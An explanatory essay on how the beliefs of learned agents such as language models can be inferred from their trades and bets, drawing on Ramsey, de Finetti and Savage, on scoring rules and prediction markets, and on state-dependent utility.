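# Inferring the beliefs of learned agents from their behaviour in transactions

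## What does it mean to say that a trained system believes something?

Belief attribution is the practice of inferring what a person, an animal or a machine takes to be true, and how firmly. The evidence is mostly what people say and do, and this is largely so for learned agents too. A learned agent is a system that chooses actions and whose behaviour comes from training, such as a language model or a program that learned to play poker by trial and reward. Suppose a language model trades on a prediction market, where traders buy and sell claims on future events. It pays $0.40 for a claim that will pay $1 if it rains in Paris tomorrow and nothing otherwise. An observer who sees the trade wants to know how likely the model thinks rain is.

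A language model has no number labelled as its probability that it will rain in Paris tomorrow. It stores weights, which are numbers adjusted by training, and for each text it reads it computes activations, the intermediate numbers that pass from one layer of the network to the next. The network does output probabilities, but they are probabilities of which token comes next, where a token is a word or a piece of one. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes a language model as turning a text into a probability distribution over the next token. After "New Orleans is in", for example, a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "banana" a low one.

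How a text is likely to continue depends on more than the weather. After "Tomorrow in Paris it will", the model divides its probability among "rain", "be", "probably" and thousands of other tokens, several of which could lead to a statement about rain. Writers may also mention rain more readily than its absence. Token probabilities still don't measure the chance of rain when the model is asked for it directly. If the model answers "40%", and the token "40" had a probability of 0.7, then 0.7 was the chance that the model would write 40. Its estimate of the chance of rain, if it has one, is more plausibly 0.40. Later stages of training change the token probabilities further. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and training moves the model towards the answers they prefer, whether or not those contain the best forecasts.

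An observer can look for evidence of a system's beliefs in its answers, its choices and its internal activations. Its stated probability is the number it gives when someone asks how likely an event is. Its implied probability is the number an observer infers from its choices when something is at stake, given assumptions about its preferences. To study the activations, researchers train a probe, a separate model that receives some of the activations but not the text, to tell whether the network treats a statement as true. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to judging from a brain scan whether someone believes a claim. Researchers who study transactions work with implied probabilities and examine how well they agree with stated ones.

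### Degrees of belief, contracts and expected utility

A degree of belief is how likely an agent thinks an event is, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. A contract on an event, such as rain in Paris, pays 1 if the event occurs and nothing otherwise. Utility is a numerical measure of how much the agent values an outcome. The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the outcome's probability. In standard decision theory, a rational agent chooses the option with the highest expected utility.

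Suppose the model's degree of belief in rain is 0.55 and its utility is the dollars it gains or loses. It is offered a contract for $0.40 that pays $1 if it rains. If it buys, it gains $0.60 if it rains and loses $0.40 otherwise, so the expected utility of buying is 0.55 × 0.60 − 0.45 × 0.40 = 0.15. Declining has an expected utility of 0, so the model should buy.

The observer has to work backwards from the purchase to the belief. For an unknown degree of belief p, buying has an expected value of p × 0.60 − (1 − p) × 0.40, which simplifies to p − 0.40. The purchase makes sense for any p above 0.40, whether 0.41 or 0.95, so the observer learns only a lower bound. Even that bound depends on the assumption about utility. If the model's instructions reward it for the number of trades it makes, it might buy at $0.40 while putting the chance of rain at 0.10.

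Inferring an agent's beliefs from its actions requires a guess about what the agent wants. Philosophers disagree about whether this is only a measurement problem or is evidence about what belief is.

### Belief as the best account of what a system does

Interpretationists take the second line. They hold that a system has the beliefs that best predict and make sense of its actions, and that there is no further fact about what it believes. One of several ancestors of this view is the work of Frank Ramsey, the Cambridge philosopher who showed in the 1920s how to recover numerical degrees of belief from preferences among gambles. Ramsey at first described a degree of belief roughly as how far a person is prepared to act on it. In a 1929 postscript, *Probability and Partial Belief*, he gave up this psychological reading and recast subjective probability as a consistency condition on the theory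 that people act to maximise expected utility. A degree of belief is then part of a theory of someone's conduct, and is presumably only as good as that theory.

Donald Davidson and David Lewis both proposed a principle of charity for interpreting a stranger. Davidson's interpreter starts by assuming that the stranger is mostly right, at least about plain matters such as whether there are chairs in the room. Lewis's interpreter also attributes errors to the stranger where anyone with the same evidence and training would have made them. Lewis's version suits language models rather well. If a model's training data ends the year before an election and the model bids confidently on the losing side, an interpreter following Lewis would suspect an out-of-date belief before suspecting irrationality.

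According to a summary by Wilder, a computer scientist who writes about the psychology of language models, Daniel Dennett holds that an entity has beliefs if one can predict its behaviour well by modelling it as a more or less rational agent that believes what it ought to, given its purposes, information and abilities. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman applied this view to language models in 2025. They define a system as having certain beliefs and desires exactly when the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) adopts this definition as a starting point.

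The word "rational" is important here. We can perfectly predict a program that buys rain contracts in even minutes and sells them in odd ones from the clock alone. One could say that the program maximises expected utility and that its belief in rain rises and falls every minute, but as Wilder points out, strange enough beliefs will fit any behaviour, and a description that fits everything is no use. The interpretation therefore needs some standard of what a sensible agent would believe and do, though not perfect rationality, which people do not meet either.

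Goldstein thinks that beliefs, on this account, are real rather than convenient fictions. In a comment on an essay in pauldfr's online newsletter, he compares them with tectonic plates, which exist if and only if they are part of the best theory of geology. If the data of psychology is behaviour, then beliefs exist if they are part of the best theory of behaviour, and nobody would call tectonic plates "as if" objects. He and Lederman call this position objective interpretationism. The philosopher David Chalmers uses the more guarded term "quasi-belief" for whatever satisfies the same definition, without claiming that it is a genuine belief. An observer of trades can use either view, since both support the same predictions.

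Lederman and Mahowald (2024) note in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* that interpretationism also requires no specific inner correlate of a belief and no consciousness; patterns in a system's behaviour as a whole can be enough.

Saying that a trained system believes something requires deciding which system is being interpreted. The same weights can produce a cautious treasurer in one conversation and a reckless speculator in another, depending on the instructions at the start. If the treasurer sells the rain contract at $0.30 and the speculator buys it at $0.60, an observer who pools the two records finds an agent that contradicts itself. Goldstein would see two agents who disagree, because he and Lederman count roughly one agent per conversation. Wilder allows that there may be an agent beneath the personas, in which case the two trades would be evidence that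 this agent is inconsistent. The choice affects every method that pools trades across conversations, because pooling them presupposes a single believer.

### Belief as an inner state

Realists about belief hold that a belief is a state inside the system that combines with other states to cause behaviour. On this view, a purchase at $0.40 is good evidence of the belief, and sometimes the only evidence, but the system can hold the belief without making the purchase, and something else can cause the purchase.

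Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that the leading attempts to explain degrees of belief through betting or preference all fail. Their targets included Bruno de Finetti, who reduced degrees of belief to betting behaviour, and Ramsey and Lewis, who tied them to preference and decision more generally. One of their examples is a Zen monk who has no preferences. He looks at the sky and thinks rain is fairly likely, but he has no disposition to bet on it because he does not care about winning or losing. Eriksson and Hájek conclude that the theory of rational belief and decision should treat degree of belief as a primitive concept, one it uses without defining it in terms of anything else.

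A language model can be in a position somewhat like the monk's. If fine-tuning has taught it to decline every wager, it has no trades on record, yet it may still answer questions about Paris weather sensibly and advise a traveller to pack an umbrella. An interpretationist can reply that giving advice is also behaviour, so the example refutes only the narrow view that belief is betting. This reply seems right for the model but less convincing for the monk, who lacks the preferences that any interpretation of his conduct would need. In either case, the absence of trades doesn't settle whether the agent has beliefs.

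Bets can also interfere with what they are supposed to measure, a problem Eriksson and Wlodek Rabinowicz discuss in *The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief* (2013). Suppose someone offers the trading model a contract that pays out if the model makes no trades today. Even if the model considered that very likely before the offer, it should pay nothing for the contract, because buying it would be a trade. The price it will pay reflects how likely it thinks the event would be if it bet, but the observer wanted to know how likely it thought the event was without the bet. Bets on rain in Paris don't raise this problem, but an agent large enough to influence the events it trades on would face it often.

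The difficulty for realism is that researchers have to find the internal state that constitutes the belief. Tsvetkov, in a thesis at Brown University, recalls an argument from around 1990 that beliefs and desires may not correspond neatly to anything in a neural network's computations. A researcher who finds a promising pattern still has to show that it functions as a belief. According to *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior*, this requires behavioural as well as internal evidence. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, accordingly examine both internal representations and dispositions to act.

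### Four conditions for a belief inside a language model

Herrmann and Levinstein look inside the network for practical more than metaphysical reasons. Researchers can read every activation of a language model, change one and run the model again, which nobody can do with a person. In 2024, Herrmann and Levinstein thought behaviour gave little evidence of a model's beliefs, because models did not plan far ahead and had no clear preferences. Bets seemed useless too, because a model cannot receive the winnings and might not care about them if it could. Part of this argument is out of date, since language models now trade, negotiate and carry out long tasks with software tools. The doubt about payment has held up better, but inference depends on whether a model's choices respond to the payoffs, which an experimenter can test by changing the payoffs and watching the choices.

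Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for calling an internal representation belief-like, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree. One of them, accuracy, requires the representation to be mostly right on questions where the model ought to know the answer. If true beliefs don't help explain a model's success, there is little point in attributing beliefs to it. Researchers can only check accuracy on settled facts, where "true" coincides with other properties, such as "easy to verify online". Herrmann and Levinstein saw the result in their earlier work. Probes that another team had trained on statements like "Paris is the capital of France" scored above 80% on common facts, but their accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% once the data included negated statements such as "Paris is not the capital of France".

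Coherence requires the representation to respect logic or, for degrees of belief, the laws of probability. The representation should also treat equivalent statements the same way, such as "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup", and it should extend to statements joined by "and" or "or". Researchers can test coherence even where nobody knows the truth. No one has counted the stars in the Milky Way, but their number is either odd or even, so the system's degrees of belief in the two possibilities should sum to 1. Coherence alone is not enough to show that a representation captures what the system believes, because a representation of what most Westerners believe, for example, may also be fairly coherent.

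Uniformity requires that one method of decoding work across subjects, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein concede that there is some weak evidence against it. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the direction in activation space which separates true from false can differ even between positive and negative statements about cities. Uniformity is also the most pragmatic of the conditions. A model might track the truth in a different way for each topic. It would then have beliefs in some sense, but no single representation of them that a probe could read.

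Use, the condition closest to trade, requires the model to draw on the representation in producing its output, as an agent draws on beliefs in deciding what to do. In Herrmann and Levinstein's illustration, a model advises someone going out in the rain to take an umbrella. If researchers push its internal representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity and the model then recommends a newspaper, they have evidence that it was using the belief. The test is harder in general, because a model that aims to inform and a model that aims to deceive both do better with true beliefs but use them very differently. The observer of the rain trade faced the same obstacle, and here even full access to the activations does not remove it.

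### What would count as success

Suppose someone offers the trading model the rain contract at a series of prices, and it buys at every price up to $0.55 and at none above it. When asked for the chance of rain, the model outputs 70%.

An interpretationist looks for one degree of belief and one utility function that account for both facts. A belief of 0.70 with a strong dislike of losing money might explain them, and so might a belief of 0.55 with a habit of overstating. The two hypotheses predict different choices in new cases. If the overstating agent cares only about expected money, it will pay up to $0.45 for a contract that pays out if the day is dry, while the loss-averse agent should pay less than $0.30. If one hypothesis keeps predicting new choices well, the interpretationist has found the belief and has nothing further to look for. Smolin and Wilder built their experiments on this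 idea, testing whether a single hidden number predicts both a model's answers and its decisions.

A realist treats the same result as a good measurement of the model's belief. The measurement is more credible if a probe or the model's own statement gives a matching result, and more credible still if researchers alter the supposed belief inside the network and the price the model will pay changes accordingly. Herrmann and Levinstein would add that the representation should pass their other tests. Someone who follows Eriksson and Hájek could accept $0.55 as a measurement under favourable conditions while denying that it defines the model's degree of belief.

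Many decision theorists would rather not choose between accounts of belief. In *A decision theorist walks into a seminar* (2026), Jessica Hullman imagines a speaker presenting work on medical decisions by language models to an audience that objects to the word "beliefs". The speaker tries "subjective distributions", then "pseudo-probability vectors", and has only begun to state a finding when the audience interrupts and the moderator ends the talk. In the discussion below the piece, Hullman says that "belief distribution" is the conventional name for the probabilities an agent reports in a decision problem, though she does not think researchers should apply the word "belief" casually to whatever a model professes. In this technical sense, a method for inferring beliefs succeeds when the distribution it recovers fits the agent's decisions under the stated assumptions about utility.

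Interpretationists and realists disagree most when a method for inferring beliefs fails. If no reasonable pair of belief and utility predicts what the model will buy next, an interpretationist has grounds to say that the model has no definite degree of belief about rain. A realist can say that it has one and that its trades are a poor guide to it, but then needs other evidence that the belief exists.

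## How is a probability read off a bet or a trade?

The highest price an agent will pay for a contract equals its degree of belief only if it values every dollar equally and has no other reason to trade or abstain. Ramsey, de Finetti and the American statistician Leonard Savage each devised a way to infer degrees of belief from choices when the agent's utility is unknown. Ramsey measured the utility first, de Finetti assumed that every dollar is valued equally, and Savage compared beliefs before knowing the utility. Below, q is the agent's degree of belief and p is a price.

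### Ramsey's even-odds event

Ramsey's procedure, from his 1926 essay *Truth and Probability*, starts with an event that the agent does not care about for its own sake, which he called ethically neutral. A coin toss will usually do. The experimenter offers a choice between a bet that pays $100 on heads and one that pays $100 on tails. If the agent wants the $100 but is indifferent between the bets, it considers heads and tails equally likely, regardless of how much it values the money.

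The experimenter can then use the coin to measure utility. Suppose the agent is indifferent between a sure $40 and a toss for $100 or nothing. Writing U for utility, U(40) = 0.5 × U(100) + 0.5 × U(0), so the step from $0 to $40 is worth as much to the agent as the step from $40 to $100. MacBride and Marion (2019), in *Notes to Frank Ramsey*, derive the general case. When an agent is indifferent between two gambles on the same even-odds event, the factor of 0.5 cancels, leaving two equal differences in utility. If the experimenter sets U(0) at 0 and U(100) at 1, then U(40) is 0.5, and the experimenter can use further tosses to find the sums with utilities of 0.25, 0.75 and so on.

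Once the utility scale is set, the experimenter can measure q, the agent's degree of belief that it will rain. The experimenter finds the sure sum s that the agent values exactly as much as a ticket paying $100 if it rains. Then U(s) = q × U(100) + (1 − q) × U(0), which on this scale reduces to q = U(s). If s is $40 and U(40) = 0.5, the agent's degree of belief is 0.5. An observer who treated dollars as utility would have put it at 0.40. *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* summarises the procedure in the same order, deriving degrees of belief last, from degrees of preference.

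Philosophers have questioned whether ethically neutral events exist. With a language model, the difficulty is likely to be more practical, because its choices can vary from run to run and may depend on which option the prompt lists first. An experimenter would probably have to define indifference as choosing each option about half the time, and check that this holds when the order is reversed. Even then, a model that has not understood the offers and picks at random would look indifferent between any options.

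### De Finetti's single price

De Finetti's method needs far fewer questions. The agent names one price for the contract, and the other party decides whether the agent must buy or sell at that price. Vicig and Seidenfeld (2011), in *Bruno de Finetti and Imprecision*, describe this price as a two-sided probability because the same number applies to bets on the event and bets against it.

Having to take either side of the trade discourages the agent from misstating its belief. Suppose its degree of belief is 0.55 and it names $0.60. The other party can then sell it the contract, and the agent expects to lose $0.05. If it names $0.50, the other party can buy, and the agent again expects to lose $0.05. Only at $0.55 does it expect to lose nothing either way. The argument assumes that utility is proportional to money, which is more plausible when the stakes are small, and that the agent is unsure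 which side it will get. An agent that knows it will always be selling will name a price above its degree of belief.

De Finetti used the same bets to show that an agent whose prices violate the laws of probability can be made to lose money whatever happens. He did not think that real people would accept every bet the scheme requires. In 1931 he wrote of replacing his own "vague, elusive mood" with that of a fictitious agent who can grade beliefs exactly. Vicig and Seidenfeld read him as defining subjective probability for idealised circumstances, in which the agent has thought the problem through. A language model that produces a price in a single pass may be far from those circumstances.

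### Savage's comparison of events

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Savage took preferences over acts as his only data. An act assigns a consequence to every possible state of the world: carrying an umbrella, for example, leads to being dry but encumbered if it rains and merely encumbered if it does not. Abdellaoui and Wakker (2020), in *Savage for dummies and experts*, set out the axioms that he imposed on these preferences. Five of them are fairly intuitive:

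- The agent can rank any two acts, and the ranking is transitive.
- If two acts have the same consequence on some event, replacing that shared consequence with another does not change which act the agent prefers. Savage called this the sure-thing principle.
- Improving the consequence on an event improves the act, unless the agent treats the event as impossible.
- Which of two events the agent would rather bet on does not depend on the prize.
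- The agent prefers some consequence to some other.

The axiom about prizes gives "more likely" a meaning in terms of choice. Event A is more likely than event B for an agent if the agent would rather win a prize if A occurs than win the same prize if B occurs. Because both bets offer the same prize, the observer does not need to know its utility, provided the agent values the prize equally whichever event occurs.

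Comparisons between bets show which events an agent considers more likely, and *Subjective Expected Utility* (Denti, 2015) sketches how to turn that order into numbers. The method divides the possibilities into 2ⁿ pieces that the agent considers equally likely, then finds how many pieces it takes to make a better bet than an event such as rain. For example, three tosses of a fair coin have eight possible sequences. If the agent would rather bet on rain than on four of the sequences, but would rather bet on five of them than on rain, its degree of belief in rain lies between 4/8 and 5/8. More tosses narrow the range. Ten tosses have 1,024 sequences, and an agent whose degree of belief is 0.55 will prefer a bet on rain to a bet on 563 of them, but not to a bet on 564, which places the number between 0.5498 and 0.5508. Once every event has a probability, each act amounts to a lottery with known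 odds, and the agent's ranking of lotteries determines its utilities.

Savage's sixth axiom guarantees that fine enough pieces exist. If the agent prefers one act to another, the states must be divisible into pieces so small that changing the consequence on any single piece does not reverse the preference. No finite set of states can satisfy this, so, as Denti points out, Savage's theory does not apply to finite sets. Abdellaoui and Wakker prove a more general theorem from weaker conditions. Their main condition, solvability, requires that if improving the worse of two acts on some event makes it the better one, then improving it on some part of that event makes the agent indifferent between the two. This allows some finite cases, such as a set of equally likely states with two possible prizes. In practice, an experimenter can add coin tosses to the problem until the pieces are small enough.

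Another objection is that Savage's derivation requires preferences over some acts that nobody could carry out. It uses constant acts, which have the same consequence in every state. *The Foundations of Statistics* gives the example of a man deciding whether to break a sixth egg, which may be rotten, into a bowl with five good ones. *Some open problems in the foundations of subjective probability* points out that the derivation needs an act that ruins the omelette even if the egg is fresh. An experimenter can describe this act to a language model and ask for a preference, but the answer is then a statement about an impossible act rather than a transaction.

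### Making a truthful answer pay

Working through a long series of choices is slow, so researchers often ask the agent to report a probability and pay it using a scoring rule, which sets the payment from the report and the outcome. The rule is proper if reporting its degree of belief maximises the agent's expected payment, and strictly proper if every other report gives a lower expected payment.

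The quadratic rule, which goes back to Glenn Brier's work on weather forecasts in 1950, is the usual example. Let r be the reported probability of rain. The agent receives 1 − (1 − r)² if it rains and 1 − r² if it does not, so it expects

q[1 − (1 − r)²] + (1 − q)[1 − r²].

The derivative of the expected payment with respect to r is 2q(1 − r) − 2(1 − q)r = 2(q − r). It is positive when r is below q and negative when r is above q, so the best report is r = q. The expected payment equals 1 − q(1 − q) − (r − q)², so a misreport lowers it by the square of the error. The incentive to report accurately is therefore weak when r is close to q. If the payments are in dollars, an agent that believes 0.55 loses an expected 2.25 cents by reporting 0.70 and a quarter of a cent by reporting 0.60.

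The proof also assumes that the agent maximises expected money. A risk-averse agent moves its report towards 0.5, where the payment is the same whether or not the event occurs. If its utility is the square root of the payment, an agent with a degree of belief of 0.80 does best to report about 0.74. Chambers, Healy and Lambert, in *Dual Scoring*, construct a rule that limits how far any report can be from the agent's degree of belief, as long as risk aversion is below a known bound. An observer who can justify such a bound can infer a range for q from each report.

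Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak proposed another method in 1964. The agent states the most it would pay for the contract, b, and the experimenter draws a price at random. If the price is at or below b, the agent buys at the drawn price. Otherwise there is no trade. Because b determines whether the agent buys but not the price it pays, overstating risks a purchase above the contract's worth, and understating risks missing one below it. With prices drawn evenly between 0 and 1, an agent that cares about expected money gains qb − b²/2 on average, which is largest at b = q. A misstatement lowers this average gain by (b − q)²/2, half the penalty under the quadratic rule.

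A variant removes the assumption about risk. The agent reports r, and the experimenter draws a number between 0 and 1. If the number is below r, the agent wins a fixed prize if it rains. Otherwise, it wins the same prize with a probability equal to the number drawn. The agent now only has to prefer a better chance of the prize to a worse one, and reporting q gets it the better chance. This scheme essentially turns Savage's comparison of rain with coin tosses into a payment rule.

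All these methods work only if the agent wants the payment, so Herrmann and Levinstein's doubt about betting with language models applies to them too. The sentence "you will earn up to $1 for an accurate forecast" is just more text in a model's input, and the experiment doesn't change the model's weights.

The proof does not depend on why an agent maximises its expected score, so it applies to a model that has learned to pursue whatever goal its instructions set as well as to a greedy one. An improper rule is a good way to test whether a given model maximises its expected score. Suppose the agent reports a probability r of rain, and the experimenter pays r if it rains and 1 − r if it does not. If the agent's degree of belief in rain is q, its expected payment is qr + (1 − q)(1 − r). This rises with r whenever q is above 0.5, so an agent with a degree of belief of 0.55 should report 1. If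 a model reports 0.55 under both this rule and the quadratic one, the payments are not producing its answer. It may still be answering honestly, out of habits acquired in training, or it may not have worked out what the linear rule rewards. Either way, the scoring rule provides no extra reason to trust the number.

Developers can make a score matter by using it as the reward in training, since it then changes the model's weights. But this training also gives the model a new disposition, so a researcher who wanted to know what the model believed beforehand has changed what they were trying to measure.

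### Inferring a belief from the size of a stake

An agent that can choose how much to buy gives the observer more to work with than a yes or no. Suppose it has wealth W and spends a fraction f of it on rain contracts at price p. It receives fW/p contracts, so its wealth becomes W(1 − f + f/p) if it rains and W(1 − f) if it stays dry. Assume that its utility is the logarithm of its wealth, which means that every doubling of wealth is worth the same to it. Leaving out a constant, its expected utility is

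q ln(1 − f + f/p) + (1 − q) ln(1 − f).

If the agent has chosen the best stake, the derivative with respect to f is zero, which gives

q(1 − p)/(p + f(1 − p)) = (1 − q)/(1 − f).

Cross-multiplying and collecting the terms in q leaves

q = p + f(1 − p).

An agent that spends a tenth of its wealth at a price of 0.40 therefore has an implied probability of 0.40 + 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.46.

The logarithm is only one possible utility function. Economists often use a family with constant relative risk aversion, in which a parameter γ sets how strongly the agent dislikes risks that are proportional to its wealth. The logarithm is the case γ = 1. For the whole family the condition for the best stake becomes

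q/(1 − q) = [p/(1 − p)] × (w₁/w₀)^γ,

where w₁ and w₀ are the agent's wealth after rain and after a dry day. In the example w₁ is 1.15 times the starting wealth and w₀ is 0.90 times, a ratio of about 1.28. With γ = 2 the implied probability is about 0.52, and with γ = 5 it is about 0.69. The same purchase could come from an agent that expects a dry day or from one that is fairly confident of rain. An agent with no risk aversion at all would spend either everything or nothing unless its degree of belief happened to equal the price, so a stake of a tenth at least counts against that hypothesis.

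Misjudging the agent's wealth causes a similar problem. If an experimenter gives a model $100 and it spends $10, f appears to be 0.10. But if the model behaves as though it were managing $1,000 on someone's behalf, f is 0.01 and the implied probability under logarithmic utility falls to 0.406. The formula also assumes that the agent could choose any stake and did not already hold anything whose value depends on the rain.

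As in Ramsey's approach, the experimenter can first estimate γ by selling the agent contracts on a fair coin at $0.40. An agent whose degree of belief in heads is 0.5 should spend about 17% of its wealth if its utility is logarithmic, and about 8% if γ = 2. The experimenter can then use the γ estimated from the observed stake for the rain contract. This works if the agent treats the two kinds of bet alike, which is plausible for small bets in the same session and less so otherwise.

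### When the agent declines to trade

At f = 0 the formula gives q = p. An agent with a smooth utility function and no other exposure to rain is nearly indifferent to risk over very small stakes, so it should take at least a tiny position whenever the price differs from its degree of belief. Risk aversion makes stakes smaller, but it does not by itself explain why an agent would refuse both to buy and to sell over a range of prices.

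Real agents sometimes refuse to trade. If an agent will buy the rain contract at up to $0.53, will sell it for $0.73 or more, and does nothing in between, its choices identify only an interval for its probability. Vicig and Seidenfeld trace the formal treatment of such cases to a 1961 paper by Cedric Smith, who replaced de Finetti's single price with a lower probability, below which the agent is willing to buy, and an upper one, above which it is willing to sell. Peter Walley's 1991 book is probably the best-known development of this idea, now called imprecise probability. On this approach, the agent may have no exact probability, and the interval can be a complete description of its opinion.

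De Finetti and Savage disagreed in a joint paper of 1962. They compared the interval to the limits one can put on a triangle's area when one knows only its longest and shortest sides. Nobody concludes from those limits that the area itself is indeterminate. They also argued that acting on an interval costs money. For example, agents might be offered 100 tickets that each pay 100 euros if an event occurs, priced at 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 100 euros, and another 100 tickets at the same prices that each pay 100 euros if it does not. An agent with a degree of belief of 0.63 buys the 63 cheapest tickets on the event and the 37 cheapest against it. An agent with the interval from 0.53 to 0.73 buys only 53 and 27, and ends up 90 euros worse off than the first agent whatever happens.

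Vicig and Seidenfeld reject the assumption that the second agent judges each ticket in isolation, and the arithmetic supports them. The 20 tickets it does not buy cost 910 euros together and pay 1,000 whether or not the event occurs. Any agent that considers them as a package should buy them, even if it has no opinion about the event. An observer who wants to know how an agent handles imprecision should therefore offer it combinations as well as single contracts.

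A gap between buying and selling prices can also have causes other than vague belief. With a fee of $0.02 a trade, an agent whose degree of belief is exactly 0.55 will buy only at $0.53 or less and sell only at $0.57 or more. An agent may also leave a gap because it suspects that whoever offers the contract knows more about the weather than it does, or, if it is a language model, because it learned in training to turn down anything that looks like gambling. The trades establish the interval, but calling it the agent's belief requires ruling out these other causes.

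Wide intervals also make the estimates calculated from them imprecise. In one of de Finetti's examples, the probability that a doctor comes to a patient's house lies between 0.80 and 0.95, and the probability of a cure if the doctor comes lies between 0.25 and 0.40. These bounds imply only that the probability of both a visit and a cure lies between 0.20 and 0.38.

### What a market price shows about the traders

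When many agents trade with one another, the observer may see only the price, which can be far from their average degree of belief. *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (Manski, 2004) showed that this can happen even in a simple market where traders care only about expected money, take the price as given, and have fixed budgets that are unrelated to their beliefs.

Each trader whose degree of belief q is above the price p spends the whole budget on the contract, and each trader whose q is below p spends it on the opposite contract, which costs 1 − p. The market supplies one contract of each kind per dollar of budget. Demand for the contract, per dollar of budget, is the share of traders with q above p, divided by p. In equilibrium this demand equals the supply of one, so the price equals the share of traders whose degree of belief exceeds it.

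At a price of p, the average belief can then lie anywhere between p² and 2p − p². Manski gives the example of a 2002 contract on whether Saddam Hussein would lose power by June 2003, which traded at $0.75. Under his assumptions, three quarters of the traders put the probability above 0.75. If their beliefs were only just above 0.75 and the other traders' were near zero, the average was close to 0.56. If they were nearly certain and the others' beliefs were just below 0.75, the average was close to 0.94. The range is widest for prices near 0.5 and narrows as the price approaches 0 or 1.

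*Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, a reply to Manski, gives conditions under which the price equals the average belief and finds that the two are usually close across a broad class of models. Logarithmic utility is one such case. Rearranging the stake formula shows that a trader with wealth W and belief q buys W(q − p)/[p(1 − p)] contracts at price p, where a negative number means a sale. Purchases and sales must cancel across the market, which happens only when p is the wealth-weighted average of the traders' beliefs. If wealth is unrelated to belief, this is the ordinary average.

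Manski's wide range comes largely from traders who stake everything on the slightest disagreement with the price. The range is narrower if traders are cautious, but the observer then has to know how cautious they are and whether richer traders hold different opinions from poorer ones. Manski suggested asking people for their probabilities directly, with a scoring rule if they need an incentive. In a market of learned agents, an experimenter with the full record of orders can also work out an implied probability for each trader, and so does not need to treat the price as anyone's belief.

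## Why can the same transactions fit different beliefs?

Most methods for inferring a probability from a trade assume that a dollar is worth as much to the agent on a wet day as on a dry one, but an agent can have good reasons to value it differently. Suppose a language model trades for an outdoor café, which earns little when it rains and then struggles to pay its suppliers. A dollar helps the café more on a wet day, so the model may buy a contract that pays out if it rains, even when the contract costs more than the model expects it to return, much as people do when they buy insurance.

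### One price, three beliefs

Let k be the value to the agent of an extra dollar if it rains, divided by the value of an extra dollar if it stays dry. As before, q is the agent's degree of belief in rain. Let p be the price at which it is indifferent between buying a small number of contracts and buying none. Each contract gains it 1 − p dollars if it rains and loses it p dollars otherwise, so at that price

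q × k × (1 − p) = (1 − q) × p,

which in terms of odds is

p/(1 − p) = k × q/(1 − q).

Suppose the agent is indifferent at $0.50. The left-hand side is then 1, so q/(1 − q) = 1/k. The agent's degree of belief is 1/2 if a dollar is worth the same in both cases, 1/3 if a dollar is worth twice as much when it rains, and 2/3 if it is worth half as much when it rains. The price fixes the product of the odds and k but neither of them separately. Economists call this an identification problem, because no amount of the same kind of data would determine the agent's degree of belief.

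Observing more trades does not remove the ambiguity. Suppose a gamble pays x if it rains and y if it does not, and let u be the agent's utility for money. An agent with a degree of belief of 1/2 in rain and k = 1 values the gamble at ½u(x) + ½u(y). An agent with a degree of belief of 1/3 and k = 2 values it at ⅓ × 2u(x) + ⅔u(y), which is 4/3 as much. Since this holds for every such gamble, the two agents rank them all in the same order. With any number of events, the ranking also stays the same if we divide the probability of one event by some factor, multiply the value of payments in that event by the same factor, and rescale the probabilities to sum to 1. Even a price of zero is ambiguous. An agent that will pay nothing for a contract that pays dollars if the dollar collapses may think the collapse impossible, or may see no use for dollars after it.

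Some differences in the value of a dollar come only from the agent's wealth, and an observer who can see the café's accounts can allow for them with the stake formula. For an agent with logarithmic utility that spent a tenth of its wealth at a price of 0.40, the formula gave a probability of rain of 0.46. If, at equal wealth, the agent also values money twice as much when it rains as when it doesn't, the inferred probability falls to 0.30, and if it values money half as much, the probability rises to 0.63.

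### State-dependent utility

Utility is state-dependent when the agent values the same payment differently depending on which event has occurred. For example, money may be worth less to someone too ill to enjoy it, or more to someone who needs treatment. Economists including Edi Karni and Jacques Drèze have built state-dependent utility into their models.

Savage's axioms exclude some forms of state-dependent utility, but they allow an agent to value every payment twice as much when it rains. The axioms require the agent to prefer $100 to $50 whether or not it rains, and to bet on the same event whatever the prize. An agent who values money more on rainy days can meet both requirements. Savage obtains a single probability distribution only because his representation also assumes that the utility of a consequence is the same in every state, and the agent's choices cannot confirm that assumption.

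In *State-Dependent Utilities* (1990), Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane pointed out that the assumption of constant value can itself be ambiguous, using payments in dollars and yen when the exchange rate is uncertain. In a simplified version of their example, a dollar will be worth either 100 or 150 yen tomorrow, and an agent is indifferent between receiving $1 if the rate is 100 and receiving $1 if it is 150. An observer who assumes that dollars have constant value will infer that the agent has a degree of belief of 0.5 in each rate. But the agent is also indifferent between 100 yen at the lower rate and 150 yen at the higher one. An observer who assumes that yen have constant value will therefore infer a degree of belief q in the lower rate such that 100q = 150(1 − q), which gives q = 0.6. The same problem would arise for a language model with a budget in dollars and a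 quota of computing time if the price of computing were uncertain.

Agents that leave a gap between their buying and selling prices are harder still to interpret. *Shape of Incomplete Preferences* drops two of the standard axioms for choice among gambles: that the agent can rank every pair of options, and that its utility is the same in every state. The remaining axioms yield a set of pairs, each made up of a probability distribution and a state-dependent utility function. If k could be anything from 1/2 to 2, the agent that buys at up to $0.53 and sells at $0.73 or more could have a degree of belief anywhere from 0.36 to 0.84.

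### What a price does reveal

Trades do reveal the agent's risk-neutral probability, which is the degree of belief it would have if it made the same trades and valued every dollar equally. For rain, this is qk/(qk + 1 − q), the price p at which the agent is indifferent. Nau and McCardle (1991) describe risk-neutral probabilities as products of probabilities and marginal utilities (the value of one more dollar), and regard an agent's probabilities and utilities as inseparable.

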